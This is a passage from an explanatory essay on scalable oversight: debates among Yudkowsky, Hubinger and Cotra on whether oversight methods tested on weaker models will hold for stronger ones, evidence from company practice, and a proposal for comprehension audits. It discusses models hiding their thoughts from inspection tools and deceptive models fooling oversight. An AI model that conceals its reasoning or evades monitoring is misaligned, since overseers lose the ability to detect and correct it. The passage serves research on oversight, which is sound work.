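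Yudkowsky supported some of this work but did not trust its results to hold for much more capable systems. A method might succeed only because the AI couldn't yet model human psychology in detail, or because training had applied little optimisation pressure. It might also fail once AI had changed the conditions in which people used the method. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to list the conditions in their experiments that might be necessary for success. Yudkowsky thought that tools for inspecting a model's thinking could provide some early warnings, but that the warnings might stop once a model could hide its thoughts from the tools.

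Hubinger agreed that it would be too late to use such tools once a model was actively trying to fool them, but thought researchers could use them earlier to understand training and avoid producing a deceptive model. If so, lessons from weaker models could be valuable even if they stopped applying later. Hubinger's main worry about the proposal was that researchers would spend their time making models useful for particular tasks and learn little about alignment in general.

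Later experiments give some support to both Cotra and Yudkowsky. An AI judge of mathematics became less reliable as training continued, and student models often did worse than their supervisors when the supervisors had to label unfamiliar images. Yudkowsky was worried about these kinds of changes in conditions. But researchers found both problems in models that posed little danger, which is a good reason to do the work Cotra proposed.

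Yudkowsky's list of conditions would also make Steel's approach more practical. For example, a company can measure whether a new model predicts or persuades people better than its predecessors without knowing the answer to any question it will ask the model in real use. If the new model is much better, the company should stop relying on debate results from its predecessors. If it isn't, the company has one less reason to doubt those results, though others may remain.

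### What companies do now

Companies have published little to show that an oversight method works beyond its tested range. Anthropic's attempt to use a weak-to-strong method in its production training system gave no clear gain. Buhl and colleagues cite commitments by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI to write safety cases or similar documents for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds. A commitment to write such a document doesn't determine what evidence it will contain.

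*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) states that there was "no documented case" of leading AI companies using scalable oversight protocols in production. Companies don't publish everything they do, so undocumented uses may exist. The claim also depends on what counts as a protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* cites work by Shao and colleagues (2025) on large-scale training for mathematical reasoning, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. That is close to debate, although people can often check the result in mathematics.

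AI systems review other AI systems' work inside these companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who said that staff have "really no choice but to ask another astra" (GPT-6 Astra) to read a model's output. The October statement is plausible for formal methods such as debate, but companies do use AI widely for oversight. The public evidence that it works comes mostly from tasks with known answers.

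The need for such evidence is growing. According to Anthropic figures cited by Bodkin and colleagues, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning that it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish information on how people intervene in AI agents' work. A low rate of intervention could mean that the work is good, or that the people supervising it can't tell when it is bad. Neither company has said what level on any of these measures would make it limit the work.

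Bodkin and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. Independent auditors would ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to stop developing it until they could. These audits could reveal when human approval had become a formality. They would be less useful for catching a mistake that everyone shares, since a good nineteenth-century physicist could have explained the aether very well even though it doesn't exist.
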